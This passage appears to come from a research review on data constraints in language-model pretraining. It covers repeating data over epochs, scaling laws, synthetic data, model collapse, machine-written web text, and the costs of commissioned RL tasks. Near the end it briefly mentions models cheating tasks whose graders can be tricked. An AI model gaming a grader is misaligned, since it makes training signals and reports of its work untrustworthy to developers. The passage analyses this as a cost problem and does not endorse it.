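Larger models overfit sooner, but a larger model is still recommended here because it repeats the data fewer times on the same compute. A model three times as large gets only a third as many epochs. The first epoch repeats no data and carries no penalty, so the number of repeats falls faster than the model grows. Going from 700 million parameters to 2.2 billion cuts the repeats from nine to two.

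### Why the 2026 advice contradicts the 2023 advice

Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, a smaller model trained for more epochs than the Chinchilla law suggests. Their full law also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the unique data. In their fit, extra parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens, so it seemed better to use compute for more epochs than for a larger model.

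Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law. The 2023 study fitted them to Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs instead of its own. Both groups used the C4 web corpus, but they prepared the text differently and used different training software. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the study's single-epoch runs, where repetition plays no part. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the new constants, the discount on extra parameters almost disappeared, and the same formula recommended larger models too.

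I̶t is a convincing explanation of where the formula went wrong, but it leaves one measurement to account for.

 

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested their advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3×10^21 operations, about 300 times the compute of the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues. A model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law suggests did better than one of the suggested size. However, the law proposed by Lovelace and colleagues, with the constants they fitted to the 2023 runs, predicts losses for the two models within about 0.01 of each other, so the comparison was probably too close to favour either side's advice.

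### How many epochs to use

Published estimates of how many times to repeat training data range from "about four" to "as few as possible", partly because researchers hold different things fixed in their experiments. Chai and Xiong compared several experimental designs using the same training method. When every model had the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15 to four as the models grew. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed at about four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A developer who builds a larger model therefore needs to cut the number of epochs only if the supply of unique text hasn't grown in proportion.

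They also measured what a repeated token was worth by comparing each run with models trained on fresh text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. In runs totaling 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. Developers who overtrain use more tokens per parameter, so they can repeat data more times before its average value halves.

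The extra loss from repetition closely followed R·N/U, the quantity Lovelace and colleagues use in their penalty. But the arrangement of the repeats also matters. Training on each portion of the corpus several times in a row was far worse than going through the whole corpus before repeating any of it. Repeating a small part many times was also worse than repeating a larger part a few times.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a mathematical analysis of a much simpler kind of model, supported by experiments on language models. In the analysis, the most that repetition can add grows slowly, with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Going from a billion tokens to 100 trillion raises the logarithm by only about half.

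### Repeating only the scarce part of a corpus

Developers rarely repeat all their data equally. They have plenty of ordinary web pages but much less high-quality mathematics or medical text, so they repeat the scarce material within a mixture of mostly fresh data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) fits a scaling law to this case.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, tested repetition at more than 100 tokens per parameter, a ratio closer to commercial practice than most of these experiments used. They repeated a fixed set of specialist text up to seven times and filled the rest of the training run with new web pages. Loss on unseen text from the same field was lowest after five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. The best number of passes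 rose slightly with model size, because the larger models were also trained on more text. A developer can therefore find a safe number of passes with a small model and use it for a larger one, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same.

Even at the best number of passes, repeated text may be worth less than new text. Li and colleagues compared repeated text with the same amount of fresh text from the same field. Four passes over the mathematics text worked almost as well as fresh text, but Wikipedia text did noticeably worse after more than two passes.

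Findings differ on which kinds of text can be repeated most. Li and colleagues found that fields with lower loss, such as mathematics and code, benefited from more passes, whereas Chai and Xiong found that repetition hurt code, the most predictable of their sources, soonest. Chai and Xiong repeated the whole corpus without adding fresh text, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested that directly.

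### Weight decay, ensembles and distillation

The penalty for repetition also depends on regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it, and patterns that occur in many passages do this more than details that occur in only one.

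Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. The higher setting made models worse when all the text was new, so it helps only when a developer repeats data heavily. Advice about epochs needs to specify the weight decay setting, because the best number of epochs depends on it. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 operations, the best model under strong weight decay had 1 billion parameters and trained for six epochs, reaching a perplexity of 20.34. Under standard weight decay, the best model had 3 billion parameters and trained for two epochs, reaching a worse perplexity of 23.13.

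Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, their best loss was 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With weight decay up to about 30 times the standard setting, loss kept falling as models grew. Extending that trend to an infinitely large model gave an estimated loss of 3.43.

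An ensemble, in which separately trained models have their predictions averaged, did better still. Each model starts from different random values and sees the text in a different order, so it may pick up patterns that the others miss. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 projected for a single model of unlimited size. Extending the trend to infinitely many, infinitely large models gave a projected loss of 3.17.

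Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as savings in data by calculating how much more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Best models trained | Projected limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 times the data | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The projected limits come from extending curves fitted to a few points, so the middle column is more reliable. Similar experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the savings don't shrink with more text.

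Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of them. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one or a group of models, avoids most of that extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a single model of 300 million parameters on the result. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

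They also continued training Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%, and they report this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. That figure overstates how much data ensembles and repetition save. Nearly 4 of the 10 points gained over the original settings at 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches of text at each training step, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens was trained without that change. Strong weight decay didn't help in this experiment.

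### Masked inputs and diffusion models

Most language models are autoregressive: they predict text from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so the model sees a slightly different version of the text each time it is repeated. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion models benefited more from repeated data than autoregressive models did, which suggested that a shortage of text might lead developers to switch.

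Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this lead and then largely removed it in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. The table shows the loss of models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both kinds of model, but especially the autoregressive one. The two were also close at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of diffusion's apparent advantage had come from comparing it with overfitted autoregressive models. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true value, so the result doesn't show that autoregressive models are better. Xu and colleagues also tuned the weight decay for the autoregressive models and reused it for the diffusion models.

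Hiding tokens also helped ordinary autoregressive models. Xu and colleagues trained them on each passage twice, once intact and once with some tokens hidden. This lowered the loss at every size tested, by about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that the method is worth as much as having about 1.3 times the unique data, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. It requires an extra pass through the model for every batch, so it suits developers who have spare compute but little text. The evidence from tests of ability is weak. The largest improvement was from 45% to 55% on yes-or-no questions where guessing would score 50%.

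To make that estimate they needed another scaling law. The Chinchilla law adds separate penalties for model size and data, which implies that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. In their experiments it helped large models more. Their formula, SoftQ, combines the two penalties:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the limit on performance shifts from model size to data. SoftQ assumes that the developer has already chosen the best number of epochs and weight decay, so neither appears in the formula. When both laws were fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used to predict the loss at 400 million, SoftQ's typical error was 0.006 and the Chinchilla law's was 0.031.

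### What small experiments imply for frontier models

All of these experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs. The largest controlled comparison between repeated and fresh text is still the 2023 one, which used a model with 8.7 billion parameters and less than 1/50,000 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

The formulas leave much unsettled at that scale, as an example shows. Suppose a developer trains a model of 20 trillion parameters for four epochs on all 100 trillion usable tokens. That would take about 5×10^28 operations, the size Villalobos and colleagues expected for the largest run in 2028. The table shows how much higher the loss would be than if the model were trained on 400 trillion fresh tokens.

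| Formula | Extra loss |
|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, fuller version, strong weight decay | 0.0004 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, with the Chinchilla constants | 0.0007 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, simple version, standard weight decay | 0.014 |
| Chai and Xiong, converted at 4 bytes per token | 0.03 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, fuller version, standard weight decay | 1.7 |

By the Chinchilla formula, the 300 trillion extra tokens would lower the loss by only about 0.016 even if they were all new. So the first two rows make repetition nearly as good as fresh text, the third makes it almost useless, and the fourth makes it slightly harmful. The last row would mean a ruined model, and I̶t

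 is not a believable forecast. It comes from extending a curve fitted to models of up to 1 billion parameters to one 20,000 times larger.

The penalty for repeating data is probably smaller at the largest companies than in this example, because overtrained models have far fewer parameters per token. A model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter over four epochs has 250 unique tokens per parameter. The simple version of the penalty is then about 0.0003, even with standard weight decay.

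The few larger runs that repeat data are consistent with this pattern, but none is a proper test. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a model with 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active, trained for four epochs on 570 billion unique tokens. Its developers repeated high-quality text because they had earlier found that this could work better than a single pass over a larger, lower-quality corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues point to Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, whose loss kept falling through 4.25 epochs. Neither model has a matching one trained on fresh text, so these runs don't show how much repetition hurt performance.

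Two to four epochs therefore seem a reasonable assumption for frontier models. That is enough to support the stock estimate's multiplier of about three, but not the tenfold gain that the 2023 formula gives for 16 epochs.

The savings from weight decay and ensembles are harder to apply at full scale. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the largest models had seven parameters for every unique token. With 100 trillion unique tokens, that ratio would require a model with 700 trillion parameters, and training it for eight epochs would take nearly 7,000 times Grok 4's estimated compute. Smaller models have less to gain from these methods because they overfit less. If the measured 3.75-fold saving did hold at full scale, it would delay the date when training uses up the stock by about a year and a half, assuming training sets grow 2.4-fold a year.

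### Mistakes to avoid

Some papers use R for the number of epochs and others for the number of repeats. The effective-data formula uses repeats, so R is 3 for four epochs. Using 4 by mistake gives an effective dataset 4.5 times the size of the original text instead of 3.7 times.

A claim that repetition "works" may mean that training for several epochs beats training for one epoch on the same text, or that it matches training on an equal number of fresh tokens. The first result is much easier to achieve, but only the second justifies counting repeated tokens as part of the stock of training data.

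Estimates can also easily count the same gain twice. The 3.75-fold saving from ensembles is measured against a standard method that already repeats its data as often as is useful. Multiplying that saving by the allowance for repetition already included in the effective stock assumes that both gains apply in full at frontier scale, which no experiment has shown.

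## Generating training text with models

A developer can have a model write new text based on a corpus instead of training on the same corpus many times. Developers call this text synthetic data, and some, such as the makers of K2-Horizon, use a great deal of it. How much it eases a data shortage depends on how much it adds to what was already in the corpus.

### Three procedures and where their information comes from

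In rewriting, a model turns an existing document into another form, such as an encyclopedia entry, a set of questions and answers or a worked maths problem. The facts come from the document, but the model chooses the wording and adds some of its own background knowledge, whether or not the developer wants it to. A model trained on several wordings of a fact is less able to rely on memorising any one of them.

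A model can also write new text from a prompt, a topic or a few source passages. Most of the content comes from what the generator learned in its own training. The generator may explain a subject better than any single web page, but it can't report an event that appears in neither its training data nor its input. If the generator is another company's stronger model, a model trained on the text also benefits indirectly from that company's training data.

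The third procedure keeps only generated answers that pass a check, and the check supplies the new information. If one answer in eight passes, identifying it provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Problems the model always or never solves add nothing, because either every answer passes or none does. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, describes a simple version in which developers took about 3,000 maths templates, changed the numbers and recomputed every answer. *Kimi K2* describes generating records of simulated tool use on a large scale for this kind of filtering. Reinforcement learning uses checks in a similar way. Filtering requires a check that is reliable and easy to run, so it suits code and mathematics much better than history.

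### Rewriting compared with repetition

*Kimi K2* compares rewriting training text with repeating it. Its developers continued training an early version of the model on encyclopedia-style text and then asked it short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewrites. Most of the gain came from the first rewrite, so cleaner text, or knowledge added by the rewriting model, may have mattered more than variety among the rewrites. For the final corpus, the developers rewrote each collection at most twice.

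A stricter test is whether rewrites help a model predict human text it hasn't seen. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the best number of epochs and weight decay, the loss on unseen text was 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of each document lowered it to 3.41, which they estimate matches the gain from training on 1.48 times as much human text. More rewrites would probably have added little. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long document raised that estimate to 1.64 times, and inserting model-written explanations between parts of the original raised it to 1.80 times.

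Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report larger data savings. They used reinforcement learning to train small generators to stay faithful to the source and to concentrate on material the new model hadn't yet learned. Across three model sizes, each with a tenth of the text the Chinchilla rule recommends, the generated text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as plain repetition. The largest model, with 2 billion parameters, averaged 58.6% on nine tests, compared with 54.5% for repetition and 57.8% for training on fresh text.

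If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a saving of s times delays the date when text runs out by ln(s) ÷ ln(2.4) years. The delay is about five to eight months for a saving of 1.48 to 1.80 times, and 17 to 23 months for a saving of 3.4 to 5.2 times. The lower range seems the safer guide because it is based on predicting ordinary text and uses a better-tuned version of repetition as its baseline.

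Even that may be too optimistic for the largest developers, because the generators in these experiments were trained on far more text than the models they helped. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, whose family was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, to generate text for a model that had only 200 million tokens of its own. A company that already trains on nearly all usable text has no generator trained on much more.

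Computing power is a smaller obstacle. A model with a billion parameters needs about 2 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. Rewriting 100 trillion tokens once means reading them all and writing about as many, which would take 200 trillion × 2 billion, or 4×10^23, operations. That is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4.

### Rewriting compared with other web text

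Other experiments replace part of a web corpus with synthetic text and keep the total number of tokens the same. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports gains of about seven percentage points on 14 tests, for models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The main comparison also favors its method, because the company rewrote carefully selected pages and compared the result with lightly filtered ones.

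A smaller experiment by DatologyAI is more informative because it holds the source text fixed. A model with a billion parameters scored 45.5% after two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text. It scored 46.2% with 20 billion fresh tokens, and 49.2% with one pass over the original 10 billion plus a rewritten version of them. When the added text came from asking a model to continue documents instead of rewriting them, the score was 46.2%, the same as with fresh text.

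Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With a large training budget, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone gave no speed-up. The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30%. But the web text was unfiltered, so ordinary filtering might have achieved some of the same speed-up.

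The choice of baseline matters just as much in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on half original text and half text rewritten with one of eight prompts from earlier research. Only one prompt beat DCLM, a strong filtered web corpus that scored 13.77, but seven beat the source corpus, which scored 11.82. Four new prompts all beat DCLM. The best, which turned web pages into maths problems, scored 15.31.

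| Experiment | Largest model in the comparison | Synthetic share | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI | 8 billion | 40% | Lightly filtered web text | 63.7% against 56.6% |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 billion | 33% | Unfiltered web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 50% | DCLM | 15.31 against 13.77 |
| Yu and Xiong | 2 billion | Varies | The same text repeated | 58.6% against 54.5% |
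| Kim and colleagues | 0.3 billion | Tuned for each run | The same text repeated | Loss of 3.41 against 3.55 |

Larger generators helped little. Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 15.31 using a generator with 1 billion parameters and 14.76 using one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion. These results suggest that the generator's extra knowledge isn't the main source of the gains. It may still contribute, because even the small generators were trained on far more text than the models they helped.

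### Writing new text, and doing without it

Text that models write from scratch has worked less well as training data. Kang and colleagues generated textbook chapters from keywords and outlines, and models trained on the chapters alone did clearly worse than models trained on web text. Models trained on one third textbook chapters and two thirds web text overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but the advantage seemed to shrink as models grew.

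Giving the generator source documents helps, within limits. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes SynthLLM, a system that extracts concepts from several documents and recombines them into new mathematical text. The paper reports that the gains began to shrink at around 300 billion tokens.

Pleias and its partners went furthest, expanding about 80 million tokens, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, into almost 80 billion. Their 600-million-parameter model trained on a small fraction as much text as Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B and came within 4.7 points of it on multiple-choice tests. It did much worse on tests that need broad knowledge of the web. Text generated this way covers only what is in the source articles or what the generating model has already learned.

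A large model can also do well without synthetic pretraining text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 35 billion active parameters, pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. Its developers used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove machine-written pages. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. Synthetic pretraining text is therefore optional at 30 trillion tokens, but less so for a developer that needs 300 trillion.

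### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones. Rare material usually disappears from their output first.

Text generated by a model can omit rare topics even when the model has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 500 cover one common topic and the other 500 each cover a different rare topic. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, choosing each topic at random. Each document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of covering a given rare topic, so the chance that none of them covers it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. About 184 of the 500 rare topics will therefore be missing from the new documents. A second model trained only on those documents can't learn the missing topics, and its own output will omit more.

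| Rounds of generation | Rare topics left if new text replaces old | Human share if developers keep all the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100% |
| 1 | 316 | 50% |
| 2 | 234 | 33% |
| 3 | 187 | 25% |
| 5 | 134 | 17% |
| 10 | 79 | 9% |

The common topic still fills about half the corpus on average, so a test of typical documents would find few problems. Real generators can lose rare material faster than this, because developers often set them to favour probable words. *SynthSentry* (2026) summarises theoretical work with a similar result, in which the distribution loses its tail but keeps the rest.

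Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for several generations. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well and produced strange errors more often. The damage was much smaller when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles.

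Developers rarely throw away their human text, though. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. For small language models trained on children's stories, loss rose over the generations when new text replaced old, and stayed steady or improved when it was added. They also proved that for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the error after n rounds of replacement is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. Roughly speaking, the batch added in round i makes up 1/i of the data and adds 1/i² of the first model's error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6.

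In the example above, keeping the original documents prevents any topic from disappearing, but a topic that the first model misses still falls from 1 in 1,000 documents to 1 in 2,000.

Later studies disagree about how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which error levelled off even when the training set stayed a fixed size, and another that argues accumulation only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that stability requires a high enough proportion of real data. To test realistic conditions, *ForTIFAI* (2025) reduces the share of human data from 100% to about 15% over six stages and counts how many rounds a model lasts before its performance drops below a threshold.

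Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues, whose experiments Kang and colleagues discuss, asked whether a corpus with some synthetic text does worse than an entirely human one. By the second definition, Dohmatob and colleagues found collapse with as little as 1% synthetic text. A developer that has run out of human text can't replace synthetic text with more human text, so the useful comparison is with training on only the human text it already has.

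The evidence from language models is fairly reassuring about training on rewritten text. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration from it, but their mixtures with generated textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict. They tested only one round of generating text and training on it, however. Today's generators have themselves trained on web pages that earlier models wrote, and nobody has tested many such rounds at full scale.

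### Machine-written text on the web

Developers who never generate training text themselves still collect model-generated text from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, collected between 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest crawl contained text written or edited by a model. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

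These figures count all the pages in a crawl, old and new. Pages from before 2022 contain almost no such text, so the share among recent pages must be higher than 24%. The share of tokens could be lower, since a page counts even if a model only edited it. Visokay and colleagues also corrected for errors in the detection software, which would otherwise have overstated the total.

The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, which were mostly small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most central ones. It was also lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones, and in other languages than in English. Filters that favour well-edited sources therefore probably remove some machine-written text as a side effect.

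It isn't clear whether machine-written text has hurt models trained on recent crawls. MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a developer can filter it out and still build a strong model, but it doesn't show that leaving the text in would have done harm. The main risk, as with sites that block crawlers, is poorer coverage of recent events, because a machine-written page may only restate another page.

One widely used detector for filtering out machine-written text caught only about 15% of it in a multilingual benchmark. A developer who relied on this detector would remove some machine-written text in English but leave most of it in other languages.

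### Signs that a synthetic corpus is failing

A loss of variety is easy to miss when reading one document at a time. Yu and Xiong checked for it by sorting 500 source texts into eight groups by meaning and seeing whether each rewrite fell in the same group as its source. With their trained generator, 99.2% did, compared with 42.2% for the same generator before training. They also measured how predictable each text was, and the untrained generator's output clustered at the predictable end.

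Prompts can also limit the variety of generated text. Pleias and its partners found that giving a large model a rotating set of instructions still produced a narrow range of questions. They fixed this by choosing six features of each question at random, including its difficulty, its style and the kind of person asking.

Generated text needs to be checked for errors separately from variety, because varied text can still be wrong. People writing independently tend to make different mistakes, but a generator can make the same one every time it writes about a topic. When Yu and Xiong's untrained generator turned documents into questions and answers, only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the source. Training raised this to 96.1%.

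Filtering out bad drafts works less well than one might expect. Suppose 35% of a generator's drafts are faithful, and a checker judges about 95% of both good and bad drafts correctly. The checker keeps about 33% of all drafts correctly and another 3% by mistake, so about 9% of the final corpus is wrong. Improving the generator first helps more than adding a second filter that makes the same mistakes.

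Average test scores can also hide a worse result on one test. At 2 billion parameters, Yu and Xiong's method had a higher average than training on fresh text, scoring 5.6 points higher on questions about everyday common sense but 2.6 points lower on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage. A developer can catch such trade-offs by measuring loss on unseen human text from many fields.

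Results for the Pleias corpus show how much the form of a test can matter. In the company's own comparison, models trained on the corpus scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice questions than models trained on two human-written corpora. When Niklaus and colleagues tested a 2025 release of the same corpus, it scored 10.03, well below DCLM's 13.77. The two comparisons used different models, baselines and tests, but a likely reason for the conflicting results is that the corpus consists largely of questions with reasoned answers. That suits tests that ask for answers in that form, while Niklaus and colleagues scored models on how well they completed text.

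Gains can also disappear as models grow. Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of human data, one weighted much more heavily towards science and mathematics. The science-heavy mixture did better on scientific text in small models. In a model with 23 billion active parameters, it led early in a training run of 20 trillion tokens but fell behind partway through. The developers suspect the cause was two sources of good but repetitive material, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Synthetic text is prone to the same repetitiveness, and most experiments that favour it use models with no more than a few billion parameters.

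## Commissioning new data from experts

Rewriting a corpus can't add a skill that nobody has written down. To fill such gaps, developers pay people who already do the work to produce new training data. This adds very little text. If an expert earns $100 an hour and writes 1,000 words (about 1,300 tokens) an hour, a trillion tokens would cost about $75 billion in pay. That would equal only about 0.3% of the effective stock of public text, which is around 300 trillion tokens. Developers therefore commission data for its quality and coverage.

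### What developers order

A demonstration is a worked example for a language model to imitate. Forethought notes that OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, under the name Project Mercury.

A graded problem comes with a way to check the answer, such as a correct number or a set of software tests. Much office work has no single right answer, so experts write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and how much each item counts. A person or another model grades the answer against the rubric.

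A training environment adds the software the model needs to do the job. Barber and Denain, who collected accounts from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe copies of a spreadsheet program, a holiday-rental site and a financial data terminal. In the spreadsheet copy, a task might be to turn raw sales figures into a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one task.

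Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a copied website usually costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging program, can cost about $300,000. Developers reuse these environments for later models and keep a model's successful attempts as demonstrations.

### An order from specification to training

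Suppose a developer finds that its language model makes mistakes when building financial models in a spreadsheet. To commission new data, the developer specifies the skill, the software and the difficulty of the tasks. It also decides whether to pay for exclusive use, which costs four to five times as much, according to two founders who spoke to Barber and Denain.

A vendor then recruits former financial analysts. Most contractors at Mercor, one of the largest vendors, used to work at banks, law firms and similar businesses, according to the press report *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*. Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from those employers, but its chief executive, Brendan Foody, acknowledged that some might do so anyway.

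Software engineers build the environment, and the analysts write the tasks, the expected solutions and the scoring guides. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) says that experts now spend most of their time making tasks harder, because the best models already solve the obvious ones. A model can draft most of a scoring guide from thousands of recordings of people doing roughly the same job, and an expert then reviews it and sets the weights. Meta has begun recording its employees' screens and has assigned about 3,000 engineers to make tasks and environments full-time.

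Quality control starts with having a model attempt each task many times. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so another expert tries it without seeing the solution. Coding tasks allow stricter automatic checks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection whose makers started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the known fix, and the fix made every failing test pass without breaking any others. These checks and earlier filters for clear descriptions and suitable tests left 21,336 tasks, or less than 5%.

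Finally, the developer trains one model with the new batch and one without it, and compares them. Large Chinese buyers run this comparison for each vendor and permanently drop those whose data adds nothing, according to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Vendors that pass can expect more work. Lawfare describes a cycle in which developers look for what the model still can't do and order data to fill the gap.

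### Why one task supports many attempts

A demonstration gives a model one example to copy, while a graded task can produce a new example every time the model attempts it. As with filtered synthetic data, the model learns only if some attempts pass and others fail.

For a model that passes a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a pass and a failure is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

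The table uses groups of 64 attempts. The last column gives the most information that 64 pass-or-fail grades can carry, which is 64 × (−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)) bits.

| Pass rate | Expected passes | Chance of a mixed result | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 6% | 0.7 bits |
| 2% | 1.3 | 73% | 9 bits |
| 30% | 19 | almost 100% | 56 bits |
| 70% | 45 | almost 100% | 56 bits |
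| 99% | 63 | 47% | 5 bits |
| 100% | 64 | 0% | 0 bits |

This fits what buyers ask for. Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted wanted the model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks the model can't yet solve, because they become useful as it improves, and dropping tasks once it passes them about 70% of the time. Grades are as informative at a 70% pass rate as at 30%, so the reason for dropping tasks at that point is probably that the model will soon pass every time, and a harder task is a better use of the compute.

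Unlike books, commissioned tasks lose their training value as models improve, because a set that suits this year's model may be mostly too easy for next year's.

### What a task costs

Barber and Denain put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare cases at $20,000. Kan and colleagues report that leading developers will pay more than $5,000 for a decent coding task.

Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, whose pay now averages just over $100 an hour, so a $2,000 task pays for about 13 hours of expert work and a $200 task pays for just over one hour. Mechanize, which makes difficult coding tasks, pays its engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each to produce one good task a week, which works out to about $8,000 in salary per task.

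Training on the task also costs money. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, the price customers paid for Grok 4. One attempt then costs $7.50, a group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task five times, with 64 attempts each time, costs $2,400. The computing itself costs less than this because customer prices include the seller's profit.

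A $2,000 task with $2,400 of compute costs $4,400 in all, or $880 for each of five groups of attempts. A group is useful only if some attempts pass and others fail. If all five groups meet that condition, each useful group costs $880. At a pass rate of 2%, only 73% of groups meet it, and the cost per useful group rises to about $1,210. The difference is larger per bit of information, which costs about $16 at a pass rate of 30% and $97 at 2%.

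Erdil and colleagues argue that developers should buy expensive tasks, because cheap, flawed ones waste the compute spent on them. All three work at Mechanize, which sells expensive tasks, so their argument is worth checking. Suppose that 90% of $2,000 tasks are sound, compared with 40% of $200 tasks (both shares are invented). The table shows the total cost per sound task.

| Policy | $2,000 tasks | $200 tasks |
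|---|---|---|
| Use every task five times | $4,890 | $6,500 |
| Drop flawed tasks after one group | $4,680 | $3,620 |

The expensive tasks are the better purchase only if the developer can't spot flawed tasks early. Impossible tasks are easy to spot because every attempt fails, but a task whose grader can be tricked is much harder to spot because it produces mixed results, as a good task does. Paying more is therefore most justified where cheating is hard to detect.

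### Vendors, revenue and forecasts

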